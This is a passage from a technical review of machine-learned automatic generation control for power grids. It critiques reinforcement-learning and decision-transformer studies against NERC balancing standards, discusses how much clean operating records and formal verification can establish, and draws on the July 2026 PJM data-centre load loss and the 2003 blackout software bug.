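| Controller | CPS1 (%) | CPS1, varied (%) | CPS2, varied (%) | Average size of ACE, varied (MW) | Commands per plant per hour, varied |
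|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARI's PI | 183.3 | 142.1 | 90.8 | 233 | 338 |
| Q-learning | 187.4 | 163.6 | 94.1 | 213 | 303 |
| Q(λ) | 185.7 | 176.0 | 95.9 | 186 | 271 |
| R(λ) | 190.3 | 184.2 | 96.5 | 176 | 269 |

With the model's normal settings, the learned controllers beat the PI controller by only two to seven points. Their advantage was large when the natural response varied, but that result needs some caution. The variation doubled the average frequency error under the PI controller, from 0.028 to 0.056 Hz. This increase is surprisingly large, given that a 40 percent error in the bias changed an area's measured response by only about an eighth in the earlier example of a plant trip. The PI controller may have been badly tuned for the varied model, and the comparison does not include a retuned one, while the learned controllers kept learning during the test.

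A province can also score well on CPS1 while the interconnection as a whole fails it. The model's epsilon 1 is 0.052 Hz, and the average frequency error under the PI controller was larger. Unless much of that error cancelled out within each minute, the interconnection failed CPS1 while Guangdong scored 142 percent.

Zhou criticises dispatch centres for "over-compliance", or moving their plants more than the standards require. A second version of the Q(λ) controller added a penalty for reversing direction. With normal settings, it scored 182.2 percent, slightly below the PI controller, but sent 19 percent fewer commands. With varied settings, it sent 22 percent fewer commands and 25 percent fewer reversals according to the thesis's table, though the text gives 29 and 34 percent. A designer can therefore include wear, which CPS1 does not measure, in the reward.

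Thirty days is long enough for a meaningful CPS1 average, but the simulated load changed in random steps and had no daily cycle. This makes the simulation a poor test of the conditions that Western areas blamed for their BAAL violations, such as the morning rise in demand.

### Learning from the old controller

A simulator never matches the real grid exactly, and a controller trained on a poor model may behave badly when it takes over. *R(λ) imitation learning for automatic generation control of interconnected power grids* proposes that the new controller first learn by imitating the PI controller, a method Zhou's thesis explains in detail. While the PI controller continues to regulate the grid, the new controller observes and chooses the command it would have sent at each step. Its reward is zero if the two commands match and falls with the square of any difference. Once the values in its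 table stop changing, an operator switches it on and the PI controller off.

In a simulation, this stage took 6,537 seconds, a little under two hours. Zhou suggests observing a real grid for a month or several months, so that the controller encounters enough different conditions. After the switch, the controller stops imitating and starts optimising the CPS-based reward. It keeps learning and keeps selecting its actions by probability, so it may occasionally try a command that does not have the highest value in its table.

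Yu and Zhang (2013) tried to make this kind of exploration safer in *基于5要素试错更新算法SARSA(λ)的自动发电控制*. Their SARSA(λ) controller tends to avoid states with large disturbances while it searches. They report that it gave better control than Q(λ) on the same two kinds of model, a standard two-area system and the southern grid.

### Deep learning and new rewards

Later studies replaced the table of values with neural networks, which can handle far more measurements. Many also dropped CPS1 from the reward. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost Efficient Distributed Load Frequency Control* (2020) trains controllers for two generating units to restore frequency after a change in load of 0.15 per unit (15 percent of the model's base power). Each controller observes only frequency and its own action. The reward combines frequency with cost and can have several maxima, depending on how the two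 are combined.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used operating data from a much larger system, the East China grid, with 4,463 buses (the nodes of a grid model) and 579 generators. The grid's existing control method divides an imbalance among the provinces in fixed proportions, which often overloads the lines between them. Their controller sets how much each plant contributes. When the monitored lines are within their limits, its reward favours low cost or low losses. When they are not, the reward penalises overloads and any remaining imbalance.

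Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of their controller on 100,000 snapshots of the grid and tested them on 20,000 more. Two copies solved every case, and the other three left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training, so they recommend training several and choosing among them, or comparing their decisions during use. The baseline divided the imbalance in proportion to reserves and caused at least one overload in every case. It was easy to beat because it ignored line limits. An ordinary optimisation that included those limits would have been a harder test.

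Each snapshot also requires one decision, which does not affect the next snapshot. The test therefore has no sequence of ACE values from which to calculate CPS1. Zhou and colleagues present the controller as an aid to dispatchers.

Two recent papers again use small test networks. *Quantum-Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Frequency Regulation Enhancement* (2025) uses one with 14 buses. In *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026), Yu, Bansal and colleagues, a separate team from Yu Tao's, use one with ten generators. They start from a controller that provably restores frequency at the lowest cost, and use a neural network only to shape the recovery. They compare this controller with a linear version when load jumps by 3 per unit at five buses, measuring how fast frequency recovers, how far it falls and how much control effort the recovery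 takes.

The baseline is fair for that question because it shows what the neural network adds. But the model uses simplified linear equations for frequency and has no scheduled interchange, so it cannot show how well an area would control its ACE. The response to a single jump in load is also weak evidence of performance over a year of ordinary balancing.

### The decision transformer

Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, uses a decision transformer, a neural network built like a language model and trained without trial and error. It predicts the next command from a sequence of past measurements and commands, together with a number for the total reward still to come. In training, that number is the reward that actually followed. In use, the operator sets it higher than any reward in the training data, hoping that the network will combine the best parts of that data.

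The test grid is a model of the north-eastern part of the Eastern Interconnection, with 140 buses, 233 lines and 48 generators. Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines, which lowers the inertia that slows frequency changes. The training data came from a PID controller (a PI controller with an added term for how fast the error is changing) running for 12 simulated hours. Shamseldein added random noise to the controller's commands so the network could learn from a wider range of behaviour.

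Ten times a second, the network receives about 700 measurements and proposes set points for the generators. Its memory covers the last 3.2 seconds. A two-stage safety check screens each proposal for overloaded lines and for a dangerous fall in frequency, and hands control back to the PID controller if the proposal fails.

The learned controller accumulated over 99 percent less ACE than the PID controller. But the PID controller's total was only 0.26 megawatt-seconds in each 40-second episode, an average of 6.5 kilowatts, so there was almost nothing left to improve. Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage can mislead on its own. The simulator also forces supply to match demand at every step, which keeps frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller is running, so it can't test how well a controller balances the two.

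The other measures are mixed:

| Measure | PID controller | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency (Hz) | 59.407 | 59.407 |
| Damping ratio in the simulated episodes | 0.0051 | 0.0019 |
| Damping ratio from the linear analysis, original grid | 0.0222 | 0.0098 |
| Dispatch cost (million dollars) | 11.47 | 11.69 |

The damping ratio describes how quickly a power swing between regions dies out, and higher is better. The PID controller had the higher ratio in both versions of the measure and cost about 2 percent less. Shamseldein argues that the linear analysis cannot capture what the network does. That may be right, but it leaves the network's effect on such swings unproven. The frequency figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported maximum rate of change is below 0.01 Hz per second, and at that rate frequency would take almost a minute to fall from 60 to 59.407 Hz, but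 the episodes last only 40 seconds.

In the main test, with the grid's inertia reduced by 30 percent, the safety check rejected 0.78 percent of the network's proposals. With the original inertia or a 15 percent reduction, it rejected nearly all of them, and the PID controller took over more than 99.9 percent of the time. Shamseldein attributes this to training on the 30 percent case, although the training data supposedly covered a range that included both other inertia levels. The check also rejected 95 to 100 percent of the proposals from a retrained copy of the network, tested with control steps from 0.05 to 1 second. All of these steps are shorter than the few seconds that usually pass between AGC readings.

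The tests of equipment failures are also limited. The simulations produced results for all 20 generator trips but only one of the 20 line trips, because the power-flow program failed to find a solution for the other 19. Shamseldein lists tests with delayed and corrupted readings as work still to be done.

### Does the reward follow BAL-003?

Shamseldein says that the reward aligns the controller with BAL-003, NERC's frequency response standard. The formula is

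reward = −(1.0 × |frequency error| + 1.0 × |ACE| + 0.1 × generating cost + 10 × violations of line and voltage limits)

This differs from the BAL-003 measure, which is the yearly median of an area's response 20 to 52 seconds after a sudden loss. The reward does not calculate that median, and a 40-second episode ends before the window does. Shamseldein also cites BAL-003 for a limit on ACE and a four-second allowance for readings, but NERC sets its ACE limit, the BAAL, in BAL-001-2 and its six-second maximum for readings in BAL-005-1.

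The reward could even discourage frequency response. The study sets the frequency bias at 10 MW per 0.1 Hz, which at 0.9 percent of peak load would suit an area with a peak of about 1,100 MW. Some single lines in the model can carry more than 1,100 MW. In the earlier example, where an area correctly exports an extra 50 MW after a loss elsewhere, this small bias would give an ACE of +45 MW. The reward would then penalise the area for its correct response, and a controller that follows the reward would withdraw the extra power.

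Shamseldein chose the weights so that frequency control would matter more than cost, but the terms have different units. In the printed formula, a frequency error of 0.02 Hz subtracts 0.02 points and an ACE of 70 MW subtracts 70. The reported dispatch cost is about $11.5 million. Even if that is the sum of the hourly rates at all 400 steps of an episode, the cost term subtracts an average of almost 2,900 points per step. Cost therefore dominates the reward unless the program rescales the terms, which the formula does not show.

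### How close the tests came to real balancing

| Study | Test grid | Disturbances | Baseline | Balancing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Four provinces of southern China | Random load changes over 30 days | PI controller in industrial use | CPS1 and CPS2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4,463 buses, East China | 20,000 separate snapshots | Division by reserves, ignoring line limits | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten generators | Sudden load steps at five buses | Linear version of the controller | None |
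| Shamseldein | 140 buses, north-eastern North America | 22 episodes of 40 seconds | PID controller | None; accumulated ACE only |

None of these studies reports BAAL results. Shamseldein's 22 episodes total less than 15 minutes, and each is shorter than one clock-minute. Of the four models, only Zhou's, which is older and simpler, ran long enough for a useful CPS1 score.

A bare PI or PID rule also lacks the filters, reserve logic and other practical parts of a working AGC system. A learned controller that beats such a rule may therefore have a smaller advantage, or none, over a well-maintained AGC system.

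### Is any learned controller in operation?

Shamseldein describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent". The results of the studies above all come from simulations or stored grid data.

Machine learning is already used in other parts of grid operation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that forecast how much energy the batteries in Texas hold and how much power large, flexible customers will use. The tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors behind unusual market prices. The paper mentions frequency control as a possible use of reinforcement learning in the power industry, but does not list it among the applications ERCOT is considering for itself.

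A forecast affects AGC indirectly. If it underestimates demand, operators may schedule too few plants, leaving AGC too little spare capacity to raise output. AGC still calculates its correction from measured ACE, using a rule an engineer wrote. A learned AGC controller would send the commands itself every few seconds, with no dispatcher in between.

An authority could be using a learned controller despite the lack of public examples. NERC's balancing standards do not require authorities to disclose a new AGC algorithm, so one could put a learned controller into service without public notice, and no one could tell from its CPS1 score.

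## How much can a good record prove about a learned controller?

NERC's formulas apply to a neural network in the same way as to a proportional-integral rule, which makes them attractive to a regulator. Every area already collects the readings, so scoring a new kind of controller adds almost no cost. A year yields 525,600 scored minutes of real operation. The result is hard to dispute because neighbouring areas share tie-line readings and the whole interconnection shares one frequency. The scores also reflect slow plants, bad forecasts and operators' mistakes, which an inspection of the algorithm alone would miss.

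A record is good evidence of how well an area was balanced last year. How well it predicts next year's balancing depends on how rare the feared failures are and how much changes in the meantime.

### Thirty clean years

Suppose BAAL violations occur at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). With three violations a year on average, the chance of a clean year is e^(−3), or 5 percent. After one clean year, an assessor can therefore rule out a rate above about three a year with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out anything lower. This is the rule of three:

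upper limit on the yearly rate = 3 / number of clean years

| True average rate of violations | Chance of one clean year | Chance of three clean years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Three a year | 5% | 0.01% |
| One a year | 37% | 5% |
| One in three years | 72% | 37% |
| One in ten years | 90% | 74% |
| One in thirty years | 97% | 90% |

An area would need about 30 clean years to show that violations come less than once a decade, and no version of a control program is likely to run that long. A clean year does rule out a very bad controller, since one that caused a violation every month on average would almost never get through a year without one. But a controller that causes a violation once in ten years and one that causes a violation once in thirty will probably both have clean records when a regulator looks at them.

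### Why half a million minutes don't settle it

Treating each minute of a clean year as a separate test adds no information about how often rare failures happen. With 525,600 clean minutes, the rule of three puts the chance of a failure starting in any one minute below 3 in 525,600, which again allows three failures over a year.

Minute-by-minute data are much more useful for measuring an average such as CPS1, even though successive minutes are correlated. If that correlation were 0.9 and decayed exponentially over longer gaps, a year of data would contain as much information about the average as roughly 27,700 independent minutes, which is still enough to estimate it precisely.

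How much a good record proves about rare failures depends on how many times the controller has met the conditions that might cause them. A year contains 365 morning rises in demand, but NERC's yearly list of sudden losses has a few dozen events at most. Large, sudden losses of data centre demand are rarer still, with three in PJM between July 2024 and July 2026. If a learned controller had handled all three well, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance of mishandling the next one would be 63 percent, since a controller that failed 63 percent of the time would still handle all three well about one time in twenty. Bringing the limit below 10 percent would take 29 successes in a row, or about 19 years at that rate.

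*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) derives conservative limits on a program's chance of failure that allow for correlated test results. An assessor can therefore drop the doubtful assumption that tests are independent, but still has no tests of conditions that never arose.

Near misses can help estimate how often longer excursions will occur. Suppose an area had 32 excursions beyond its BAAL longer than 5 minutes in a year, and the count halved with each additional 5 minutes, down to 2 longer than 25 minutes. If that pattern continued, one excursion a year, on average, would last longer than 30 minutes, even if none had so far. The projection works only if long excursions have the same causes as short ones. Ordinary swings in demand might cause the short ones, while a frozen reading or an untrained response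 causes one longer than 30 minutes.

### A changed controller and a changed grid

Strictly, a record applies only to the version of the controller that produced it. If an authority retrains its controller every three months, no version has a record longer than that, and three months without a violation only puts an upper bound of about 12 violations a year on the rate. A controller that keeps learning in service, as Zhou's does, has no fixed version for a record to apply to.

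Changing the gains of a proportional-integral controller also makes a new version, but an engineer can calculate the effect of a 10 percent higher gain. The effect of retraining is harder to predict. In the East China study, changing only the random numbers used in training produced two versions that solved every test case and one that failed in 0.43 percent of them. A test with only a few hundred cases might have missed this difference.

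The grid changes too. PJM's fast regulation signal, for example, stopped working well once many batteries followed it. Demand may now be changing faster than the plants. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load, such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines, and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May as a Level 3 alert, NERC's highest level, found that companies' "robust historical experience" with traditional demand had generally not given them sufficient processes for dealing with computational loads. Its recommendations are not binding. One is that planners should review stability again after a "qualified change", such as growth of a site, new electrical settings or a switch to a significantly different use. Another is that some commissioning tests may need repeating after a significant change.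 The alert is about data centres, but by the same logic, retraining an AGC controller would be a qualified change.

### When 3,800 MW of demand disappears

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. The apparent cause was badly tightened bolts, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation that includes preliminary findings from the utility Dominion. Protective equipment cleared the fault within two to three cycles of the alternating current, as designed, and then automatically tried to put the line back in service. As voltage dipped, data centres switched to backup generators, removing 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. This loss of demand pushed voltage up, and another 1,099 MW of demand disconnected.

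PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute. Its ACE went from −246 to +3,928 MW, and frequency reached 60.092 Hz, above the Eastern trigger limit of 60.054 Hz. Operators cut generation and ended the BAAL excursion within nine minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, so PJM had to serve that demand again.

By the balancing standards, this was a good result. Nine minutes is not a violation, and with an assumed bias of −1,500 MW per 0.1 Hz, even nine minutes at the peak ACE and frequency would take only about 0.13 percentage points off PJM's annual CPS1 score. Operators and existing systems handled the event, so it is not evidence for or against learned control, but it is a good example of a disturbance outside the training data. PJM reports that the two earlier drops were about 1,500 MW each, so a network trained on everything PJM had recorded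 up to 21 July would have had no example of a data centre loss more than about 40 percent as large as the July drop. The July drop also exceeded the 3,209 MW loss of generation that BAL-003-2 requires the East to be able to withstand, and it raised frequency, whereas losing generation lowers it.

An engineer can calculate how the simple integral controller would respond to an ACE of +3,928 MW. With a time constant of 100 seconds, it would lower its correction by about 39 MW every second, and the plants' limits would determine how generation actually changed. A neural network might respond just as sensibly, or its output might level off or even reverse outside the range it was trained on, and years of good scores at smaller errors would not show which would happen.

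The alert also covers oscillations. NERC issued it because load reductions and oscillations were happening within seconds, leaving little or no room to respond in real time, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports swings in Texas of about 40 MW at a large load in July 2024, and others in October of about 50 MW from peak to peak, repeating about 23 times a second.

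AGC is far too slow to counter an oscillation like that, but the oscillation could distort the readings it uses. Suppose a tie-line carries a 50 MW swing at 23.01 Hz and AGC samples the meter every four seconds. The swing completes 92.04 cycles between readings, so each reading falls 0.04 of a cycle later in the swing than the last. The readings therefore trace a false wave that repeats every 100 seconds and ranges 25 MW either side of the true average. Meters that filter the signal before sampling prevent this. Without such filtering, any controller could respond to the false wave, and a learned one might have had no such pattern in its training data.

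Ride-through rules, which require a site to stay connected during a brief disturbance, should make the drops smaller. On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve such rules, effective 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM says the rules would have mitigated the July event if the sites had followed them. If the rules work, the mix of disturbances will change again, so a controller retrained on events from 2026 will be operating on a different grid in 2028.

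### One fault in many areas

The data centres that disconnected from the grid in July were separate sites, but a single line fault affected them all and their protection was similarly sensitive. PJM had seen the same problem earlier with wind and solar plants, whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set them. Balancing areas that buy the same AGC controller could share a flaw in the same way.

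Suppose the Eastern area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz is 70 MW short because of a fault in its controller, while every other area has an ACE of zero. At the East's 2025 bias settings, frequency falls by only 0.0015 Hz and the area scores 168 percent for the minute. Now suppose the same controller runs areas that together have 40 percent of the East's total bias, and the fault leaves each of them short in proportion to its bias. Together they are 1,320 MW short, and frequency falls by 0.028 Hz. The first area is still 70 MW short, but its score for the minute falls to −405 percent.

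Even then, no area has exceeded its BAAL, which is 104 MW for the first area at that frequency. An area that normally scores 160 percent could spend more than a month of the year in this state before it failed CPS1 for the year. The BAAL limits the damage, but its 30-minute grace period applies to all the areas at once.

Every controller in an interconnection reads the same frequency, so the same event could trigger a fault in many of them at once. A learned controller that misbehaves above 60.08 Hz would have misbehaved on 22 July in every Eastern area that used it. Operators would have seen the frequency immediately, but not that one program was responsible. Finding that out from the scores would require someone to compare the areas minute by minute afterwards and know which ones used the program.

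Clean years are also harder to count when areas share software. If ten areas run the same controller for three years without a violation, they accumulate 30 area-years, which seems enough to rule out violations more often than once a decade. That count is fair for local problems, such as a slow coal plant, if the areas have similar conditions. But if a fault is triggered by frequency, ten areas that go through the same event count as closer to one test than ten.

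The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada exposed a fault of this kind in control-room software. The alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed because of a bug in GE's widely used XA/21 system. The bug was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run with particular timing. According to The Register (2004), GE had more than three million hours of operation in which nothing had triggered it. OODA Loop (2004) quotes a FirstEnergy spokesman as saying, "It had never evidenced itself until that day."

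Three million hours is 342 years for one installation. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper bound of about one per million hours on the failure rate. But a hundred installations run for 876,000 hours a year, so the same record is compatible with a failure at one of them every 14 months. Other American and Canadian companies using the system were told to install a patch, according to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*. GE Energy (2004) disputed that its software had caused the blackout and said operators still had access to accurate information.

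Regulators could limit failures shared across balancing areas without reading any code. They could keep a register of which areas run which version, cap the share of an interconnection's frequency bias controlled by one version, and have areas install updates at different times. These measures would reduce the savings from common software.

### Ways to gain evidence sooner

The rule of three uses only the record. An assessor who already has good evidence about a controller can conclude more from the same clean year. Suppose the controller is either good, averaging one violation every 30 years, or bad, averaging one a year. After a clean year, an assessor who started at even odds should be 72 percent confident that the controller is good. An assessor who started at 95 percent because of earlier tests should be 98 percent confident. If the tests justify that initial 95 percent, they contribute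 more to the final confidence than the clean year does.

**Replay** is the easiest such test to run. An engineer feeds the controller the recorded readings from past events and examines its commands. Authorities must keep several years of readings, so an engineer could test the controller on every large disturbance from that period in one afternoon. The vendor must not have trained on the events used, and the July 2026 drop will lose much of its value as a test once it enters everyone's training data. Replay also can't show how the grid would have responded to the new controller's commands. If the controller would have cut output twice as fast, the later readings would have been different, and only a model of the grid can supply them.

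**Stress simulation** uses such a model to create events that have not happened, such as a drop of 6,000 MW or a drop that coincides with late or missing readings. GE's engineers could reproduce the XA/21 bug only by inserting delays while feeding in alarms. They already knew they were looking for a bug, but a test that varied the timing at random might have found it earlier.

The reliability of a simulation's results depends on the accuracy of its model. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that planning studies had not predicted the data centre losses that NERC had analysed since 2022. Under the May alert, planners are to model how these loads disconnect and reconnect, and to collect the sites' protection settings. With those models, 3,000 random simulated events without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent for the kinds of events simulated, but not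 for kinds that nobody thought to include.

Replay and simulation test a controller's behaviour using its inputs and outputs, without needing access to its code or weights, so a vendor could keep its design secret. Neither method covers every possible input. Formal verification aims to cover them all with a mathematical proof about the controller itself.

**Running in parallel without authority** tests the new controller on real data. It receives live readings and calculates commands, but only the old controller moves the plants. This would quickly expose crashes, bad handling of missing data and strange commands on ordinary days. It is less useful for judging control, because the new controller's commands are never carried out and their effects never appear in its readings. Suppose an area is 100 MW short and the old integral controller, with a time constant of 100 seconds, adds 100 MW and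 removes the error. A parallel controller with a time constant of 50 seconds receives the same errors and calculates a correction of 200 MW. It seems to overshoot by 100 MW, but if it had been in control, the error would have shrunk sooner and it could have stopped at 100 MW. More dangerously, a controller that would make the plants swing back and forth can appear stable while the old one keeps ACE small.

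A trial may also include too few disturbances to test the controller. If large load drops occur three times every two years on average, a six-month trial has a 47 percent chance of containing none.

**Staged authority** tests the learned controller in closed loop while limiting the harm it can do. The area with B = −100 might first let the learned controller move its plants by at most 20 MW in either direction, with the conventional controller supplying the rest. The conventional controller could cancel the learned controller's worst possible choice with 20 MW of its own, and even an uncorrected error of 20 MW would be well inside the area's BAAL of 146 MW at 59.98 Hz. The balancing authority could then raise the limit to 50 MW and later to the full range.

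The conventional controller makes an early stage safe by compensating for the learned controller's mistakes, but this also weakens the stage as evidence, because the area's ACE would look good whether or not the learned controller performed well. A fallback has the same effect. In Shamseldein's tests at normal inertia, the fallback PID controller was almost always in control, so a good score would have reflected its performance. The authority therefore needs to record both controllers' commands and which one was in control. BAL-001-2 does not require this. Performance at 20 MW also may not predict performance at 500 MW, since large commands push plants to their ramp limits.

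It makes more sense to move a controller up a stage after a set number of events than after a set number of months. The authority could require, for instance, 60 morning rises in demand and five plant trips at each limit, and use replays and simulations for events too rare to wait for. A retrained controller would have to start again. The authority can repeat the replays and simulations within days, but the live stages take months, so a controller retrained every quarter might never get beyond its first 20 MW.

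## What could a review of the controller's internal logic establish?

A review could in principle cover events that no operating record contains, such as a loss of demand twice as large as any previous one. People use "review" for four different activities, and what a review establishes depends on which of them the reviewer does.

| Review | Conventional AGC loop | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code and settings | Gains, filters, deadbands and signs, which are enough to calculate the response to any error | The program around the network (inputs, limits, reward, fallback), but not what the weights do |
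| Explaining decisions | An exact breakdown of each command | An approximation, usually valid near one operating point |
| Proving properties | Stability, by standard calculations on a grid model | Stability if the design allows it, or limits on the output over a range of inputs |
| Checking training data and process | Records of tuning and testing | Which events the network learned from, and how its developers chose among versions |

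An engineer can often find a fault in a conventional loop by reading its program. In the 2009 case, a Western authority's AGC left out the time-error correction for three months, and an engineer could have found the error by comparing the program with the ACE formula. A network's weights can't be compared with a formula in this way. Shamseldein's decision transformer uses about 179,000 weights just to convert about 700 measurements into 256 internal numbers at every step. A reviewer can still check everything outside the weights by reading. For example, the mismatched units in the reward and the unusually small frequency bias both appear in the published formulas and settings.

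An engineer can explain a conventional loop's commands exactly. In the earlier example with an ACE of −70 MW, the integral controller raised its correction by 2.8 MW in one cycle, of which 2 MW came from the interchange error and 0.8 MW from the frequency error. To explain a network's commands, an engineer can change one input slightly and measure how the command changes, or fit a simple formula to the commands and study the formula. Either method can expose a gross fault, such as a network that does not respond to the frequency reading. But a formula that matches the network closely for an ACE of up to 200 MW may be badly wrong at the +3,928 MW that PJM reached in July 2026.

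Training records can show which conditions a network wasn't trained on, but not how it will behave in them. Shamseldein attributed the mass rejections at two of the three inertia levels to training on the third, and a reviewer with the records might have expected trouble at those two levels before any test. Such records, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, can also show whether a vendor trained the network on the events it later offers as a replay test.

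### Building stability into the network

A grid is stable if its frequency settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise. If the measure keeps falling, the system must come to rest, just as a ball rolling in a bowl stops as friction drains its energy.

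Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, applied this method to inverters that respond to frequency within seconds. This is the job of governors rather than AGC, but the example makes the method easy to follow. Each inverter reads only the frequency at its own bus and uses a small neural network to set how much its power changes. The network is constrained so that its output is zero when frequency is on schedule and its response never weakens as the deviation grows.

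The network's construction enforces the second constraint. The graph of its output is a chain of straight segments, and each neuron changes the slope at one bend. For example, if three neurons have weights of +100, +200 and −250 MW per 0.1 Hz, the slopes are the running totals, which are 100, 300 and 50. None is negative, so the constraint holds. The training program adjusts the slopes, keeps them at zero or above, and calculates the weights from them, so training can't break the constraint. Each network in the tests had 20 neurons, few enough for a reviewer to check the constraint by adding the weights.

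The proof uses a standard model of each bus, the swing equation:

M × dω/dt = p − D × ω − u(ω) − F

Here ω is the frequency deviation, M the inertia, p the net power supplied before control, and D the natural response of generators and customers. The controller's output u is the amount by which the inverter cuts its power (negative when it adds power), and F is the flow to neighbouring buses. The proof has four steps.

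1. At rest, all buses share one deviation, ω*. Adding up their equations cancels the flows and leaves: total p = total u(ω*) + ω* × total D. The right side rises with ω*, so only one value fits, and the grid has a single resting point.
2. The Lyapunov function V adds the kinetic energy of deviations from ω* to the energy stored in the angles between buses, plus a small cross term. It is zero at the resting point and positive around it.
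3. Leaving out the cross term, the controller at each bus changes V at a rate of −(ω − ω*) × (u(ω) − u(ω*)). Because u never falls as ω rises, the two brackets never have opposite signs, and the controller never adds energy. The natural response D removes some.
4. With the cross term included, V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion c per second, so V after t seconds is at most its starting value times e^(−ct).

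The guarantee doesn't depend on the exact inertia or the layout of the lines, but it assumes lines without losses, constant voltages and controllers that act without delay. The theorem also seems to allow too many starting conditions. It limits the angles between connected buses to less than 90 degrees but doesn't limit the difference between their frequencies. If two buses start with very different frequencies, the angle between them can pass 90 degrees, where the proof no longer applies.

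Cui and colleagues tested the design on a New England model with 39 buses and 10 generators, using more detailed generator equations than the proof does. The constrained network was stable and had an average cost about 11 percent lower than the best linear controller. A network trained without the constraints also converged to a reasonable training cost, but in use it produced large and growing oscillations. Each training run covered only two seconds, and a finite set of runs can't show that all other runs would be stable.

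### Bringing frequency back to schedule

A controller that responds only to the present deviation can't return frequency to schedule, which is AGC's job. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, extended the idea to this task with distributed averaging-based integral control. Every bus keeps a running total, s, and exchanges cost information with a few neighbours. Leaving out the scaling factors:

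rate of change of s = −(frequency error) − (own marginal cost − neighbours' marginal costs)

In the standard version, the bus adds power in proportion to s. Jiang and colleagues replace the fixed proportion with a neural network whose output must rise with s and pass through zero.

The proof that frequency returns to schedule uses a cancellation much like the one for ACE. At rest, every bus has the same frequency error and no running total changes. When the equations for all the buses are added with suitable weights, every cost gap appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the frequency error is left, so it must be zero. The cost gaps must then also be zero, which means that the buses share the work at the lowest total cost. This works for cost curves that have the same shape apart from scaling. The other half of the proof relies on the network's rising output and uses a Lyapunov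 function to show that the grid reaches this resting point from nearby.

In a test on the 39-bus model, consumption jumped by 3 per unit (300 MW) at three buses. Frequency returned to its nominal value and the marginal costs converged. The test compared the controller with a grid that had no added control, so it doesn't show an advantage over ordinary AGC. Jiang and colleagues leave open how well the controller works when the grid behaves in ways their model omits.

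In both designs, the guarantee comes from the shape of the controller's response. A reviewer has to confirm that the neural network has the required structure and that the grid meets the proof's conditions, but doesn't have to interpret millions of weights. Retraining changes the weights but not the structure, so the guarantee still holds.

Neither design could be used as AGC unchanged, however. The models have no balancing areas or scheduled interchange, and the proofs treat time as continuous, while AGC receives readings every few seconds. A response that rises with the error and passes through zero can still be too steep when readings are seconds apart. If each cycle corrects 240 percent of the remaining error, an ACE of −100 MW becomes +140 MW, then −196 MW. A proof for real AGC would need a numerical limit on the slope, which a reviewer could check just as easily.

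### A proof on a smaller model

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, restrict the network's shape less and add a stability condition to its training. An optimiser given the size of each disturbance first calculates how a wind turbine should respond. The network is then trained to imitate those responses from measurements alone. To prove stability, they replace each neuron's output with a range between two straight lines. If a Lyapunov function decreases for every output within those ranges, it also decreases for the actual network.

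The underlying model is linear and has four variables: generator speed, mechanical power, valve position and turbine speed. The first trial used a simple linear controller. Without a stability condition, it kept frequency above its limit during the first dip but then became unstable; with the condition, it settled. The neural network did well in a much more detailed simulation of a microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. A 0.75 MW imbalance lowered frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the safety limit, with it.

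The proof by Kamal and colleagues covers stability but not the frequency limit, so "performance-guaranteed" in the title overstates the result. Some runs on the four-variable model slightly breached that limit. The detailed simulation also used a slightly different controller from the one in the proof, with a deadband added to suppress small false commands when there was no disturbance. These gaps may be harmless in a microgrid, but a certificate that read only "stable" would not disclose them.

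### Verifying a finished network

Neural network verification is used to try to establish whether a trained network's output can break a given rule for any input in a given range. For AGC, the rule might be that the command must lower generation whenever ACE is between +100 and +5,000 MW and frequency is above 60 Hz. Checking that rule doesn't require a grid model. Such a check could have shown before July 2026 whether a network would respond in the right direction to an ACE as large as PJM's.

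Many neural networks use neurons whose output is zero for a negative input and equal to the input otherwise. Exact methods treat each neuron as a switch that is either on or off. Twenty undecided switches allow about a million combinations, and 300 allow about 10^90. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of undecided switches.

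Faster tools draw straight lines above and below each neuron's response. For inputs from −1 to 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3, so at an input of zero it gives 0.75 where the true output is 0. The tools carry these lines through the whole network to calculate a guaranteed range for the final output. If the range is too wide to decide the question, they split the inputs into smaller boxes and repeat the calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading tool, lists three possible results: verified, falsified and unknown.

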